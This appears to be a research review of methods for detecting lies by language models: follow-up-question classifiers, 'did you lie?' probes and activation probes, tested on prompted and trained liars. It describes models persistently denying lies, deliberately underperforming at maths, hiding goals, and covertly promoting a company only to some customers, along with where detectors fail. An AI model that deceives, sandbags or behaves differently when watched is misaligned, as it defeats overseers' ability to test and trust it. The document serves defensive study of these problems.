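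GPT-3.5 never admitted lying when asked directly, "Did you just lie?" Its lies were also quite persistent: when asked other follow-up questions about them, it reaffirmed them more than 80% of the time, although its instructions didn't tell it to. However, its answers to unrelated questions revealed signs of lying that its denials did not.

The classifier seems to have partly detected a readiness to lie again. Across a range of prompts, its output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model's next answer would be a lie. It could wrongly flag a model that had been told to lie but hadn't lied yet, and could miss a lie if the model had since been told to be truthful. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying.

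The classifier's output is therefore better evidence of how the model is likely to behave in the rest of the conversation than of whether it would repeat the lie in a fresh sample. Small changes in wording could alter that behaviour. When told to ignore the order to lie and answer truthfully from then on, the model still lied 28% of the time after one version of the instruction and 1% after a nearly equivalent one.

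The role-play results leave out how often the model lied. The prompts didn't tell it to lie, and it sometimes told the truth, so the researchers resampled each scenario until they got a clear lie. The 0.76 measures how well the method recognizes these lies. Counting the discarded honest replies would have given an estimate of q for each scenario.

### The 2026 retest

A method of the same name was a baseline in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, the competition used models from three families with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions trained to lie in different styles. The organisers identified lies by eliciting the models' beliefs, much as MASK does.

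The unrelated-questions baseline had an average AUROC of 0.57 across three model families and two datasets. It reached 0.79 for Gemma on one dataset, but the other five results ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 and averaged 0.52, barely better than guessing.

The competition differed from the original study in both its models and its lies, so this result alone doesn't show why the method did worse. Cooney and colleagues retrained the classifier for each model, which narrows down the explanation. The classifier still did well on prompted lies, with a median AUROC of 0.93, but scored only 0.62 on models trained to hide something.

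One possible reason is that these hidden-habit models lie about a single subject. Concealing what it knows about the user's gender need not change how a model answers a question about Venezuela. But the original study suggests that narrow lying can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-3.5 was told to lie about only one topic, the full set of questions still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for the factual questions alone.

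EleutherAI detected deception with an average AUROC of 0.93 without asking the tested model any further questions. A smaller model answered the original question itself, listed the claims in the tested model's reply and judged whether they were deceptive. This method can catch a falsehood that is the same in every sample, as long as the smaller model has the relevant facts. It is less useful when only the tested model has them, for example when the falsehood is about its own hidden goal.

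### "Did you lie?" and "Did the AI lie?"

Hopkins and colleagues found that third-person questions had an advantage over first-person ones for models of every size. Without any extra training, Qwen3-235B could tell its lies from its honest replies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B's AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the question, and smaller models performed close to chance.

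The questions differed in more than wording. The basic first-person version allowed only a one-letter answer, while the third-person version left out the system prompt and let the model write out its reasons before giving a score from 1 to 100. Some of the third-person version's advantage could therefore come from the extra reasoning, although the researchers also tried a first-person version that allowed reasoning.

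A correct answer to the third-person question doesn't show that the model remembers lying, either. If a transcript says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, any model that knows the capital can tell that this is false. The question may still help detect a stable lie, because the model can judge the claim from outside the role in which it lied. But it can't help much when the model doesn't know the truth and the transcript contains no sign of it.

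Training on examples of half the types of lie raised Gemma's AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but its AUROC on the other types levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on models playing chess badly on purpose, which is another form of feigned inability. The researchers think their detectors had learned the surface features of each situation. If so, a detector that recognizes a lie under one kind of pressure may miss the same lie under another.

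### Testing models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to deny a habit might have learned to repeat the denial without believing that it has the habit.

They therefore trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour and searched the models' written reasoning for signs of the belief. They also gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief was useful but the question didn't mention it. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these cases when built on Qwen 3.5, and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The models that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths problems.

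The researchers then compared several detectors. For one, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and applied a probe to its activations as it answered yes or no, rather than relying on the answer. They trained this probe on honest replies, lies followed by confessions and lies followed by denials, so it can in principle detect a lie even when the model denies it. Another probe uses the activations from the original reply. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

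| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the original reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold for calling a reply a lie. The researchers set each detector to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold worked badly for the trained models. The two probes could still rank lies above honest replies fairly often, as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

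A language model that read the suspect's private reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the comparison favours it because the researchers had removed replies whose reasoning did not clearly show the suspect's belief.

They also gave the original, untrained models the system prompts behind the gender behaviour. On these prompted models, the probe that follows "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the other two detectors in the table were again close to chance. The kind of lie seems to be enough to make those two fail, but the "did you lie?" probe probably did worse on the trained models because of the training itself. A denial may therefore be harder to detect when training produced it than when a prompt did, even if the model says much the same thing.

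### The answer can stay the same while its probability shifts

*Telling FIBS* got better results from seven of these models and one of its own. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities of answering yes and no. This separated false denials from honest ones with a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight models. A large probe of a new design, trained on more than 150,000 transcripts, did about as well. The researchers kept only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning and honest denials that raised no suspicion of lying, which may have made the task easier.

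A tester who only sampled answers to that question might not see the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of answering "no" is 2% after every lie and 0.1% after every honest denial. Those probabilities would give a perfect AUROC, but ten sampled answers would all be "yes" 82% of the time after a lie and 99% of the time after an honest denial, so the claim to have been truthful would usually look stable in both cases.

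The same study also tested stability directly. The researchers picked multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten neutral samples. They then added an answer key as a hint that could lead the model to a different answer, and sampled each prompt up to 16 times. On between 197 and 601 questions per model, the same hinted prompt changed the model's answer in some samples but not in others.

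The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the probabilities of yes and no almost perfectly separated answers that depended on the key from answers that didn't, so these models could in effect tell the two apart. Not every changed answer was necessarily a lie, since a model might have accepted the key as correct.

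### The same denial under two system prompts

The model trained for *Telling FIBS* promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. With free-plan customers, it behaves like the original model. It can deny having the hidden goal under either prompt.

For business customers, the large probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, it caught 94% of the false ones. For free customers, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe flagged 2% of the denials at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, one that does not believe it has the goal.

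The low score could also mean that the probe fails to detect the lie in that setting. But the training had deliberately kept the model's behaviour with free customers close to the original, which makes the researchers' explanation plausible. In a related result, the probe poorly detected false denials by one of the models that underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Including an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93.

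If the researchers are right about Bird Labs, the same denial is a lie to one customer and an honest answer to another. Resampling under either system prompt could return that denial every time, and a tester who used only the free plan could question the model at length without finding a lie. The tester would have to repeat the follow-up questions under each system prompt used in deployment.
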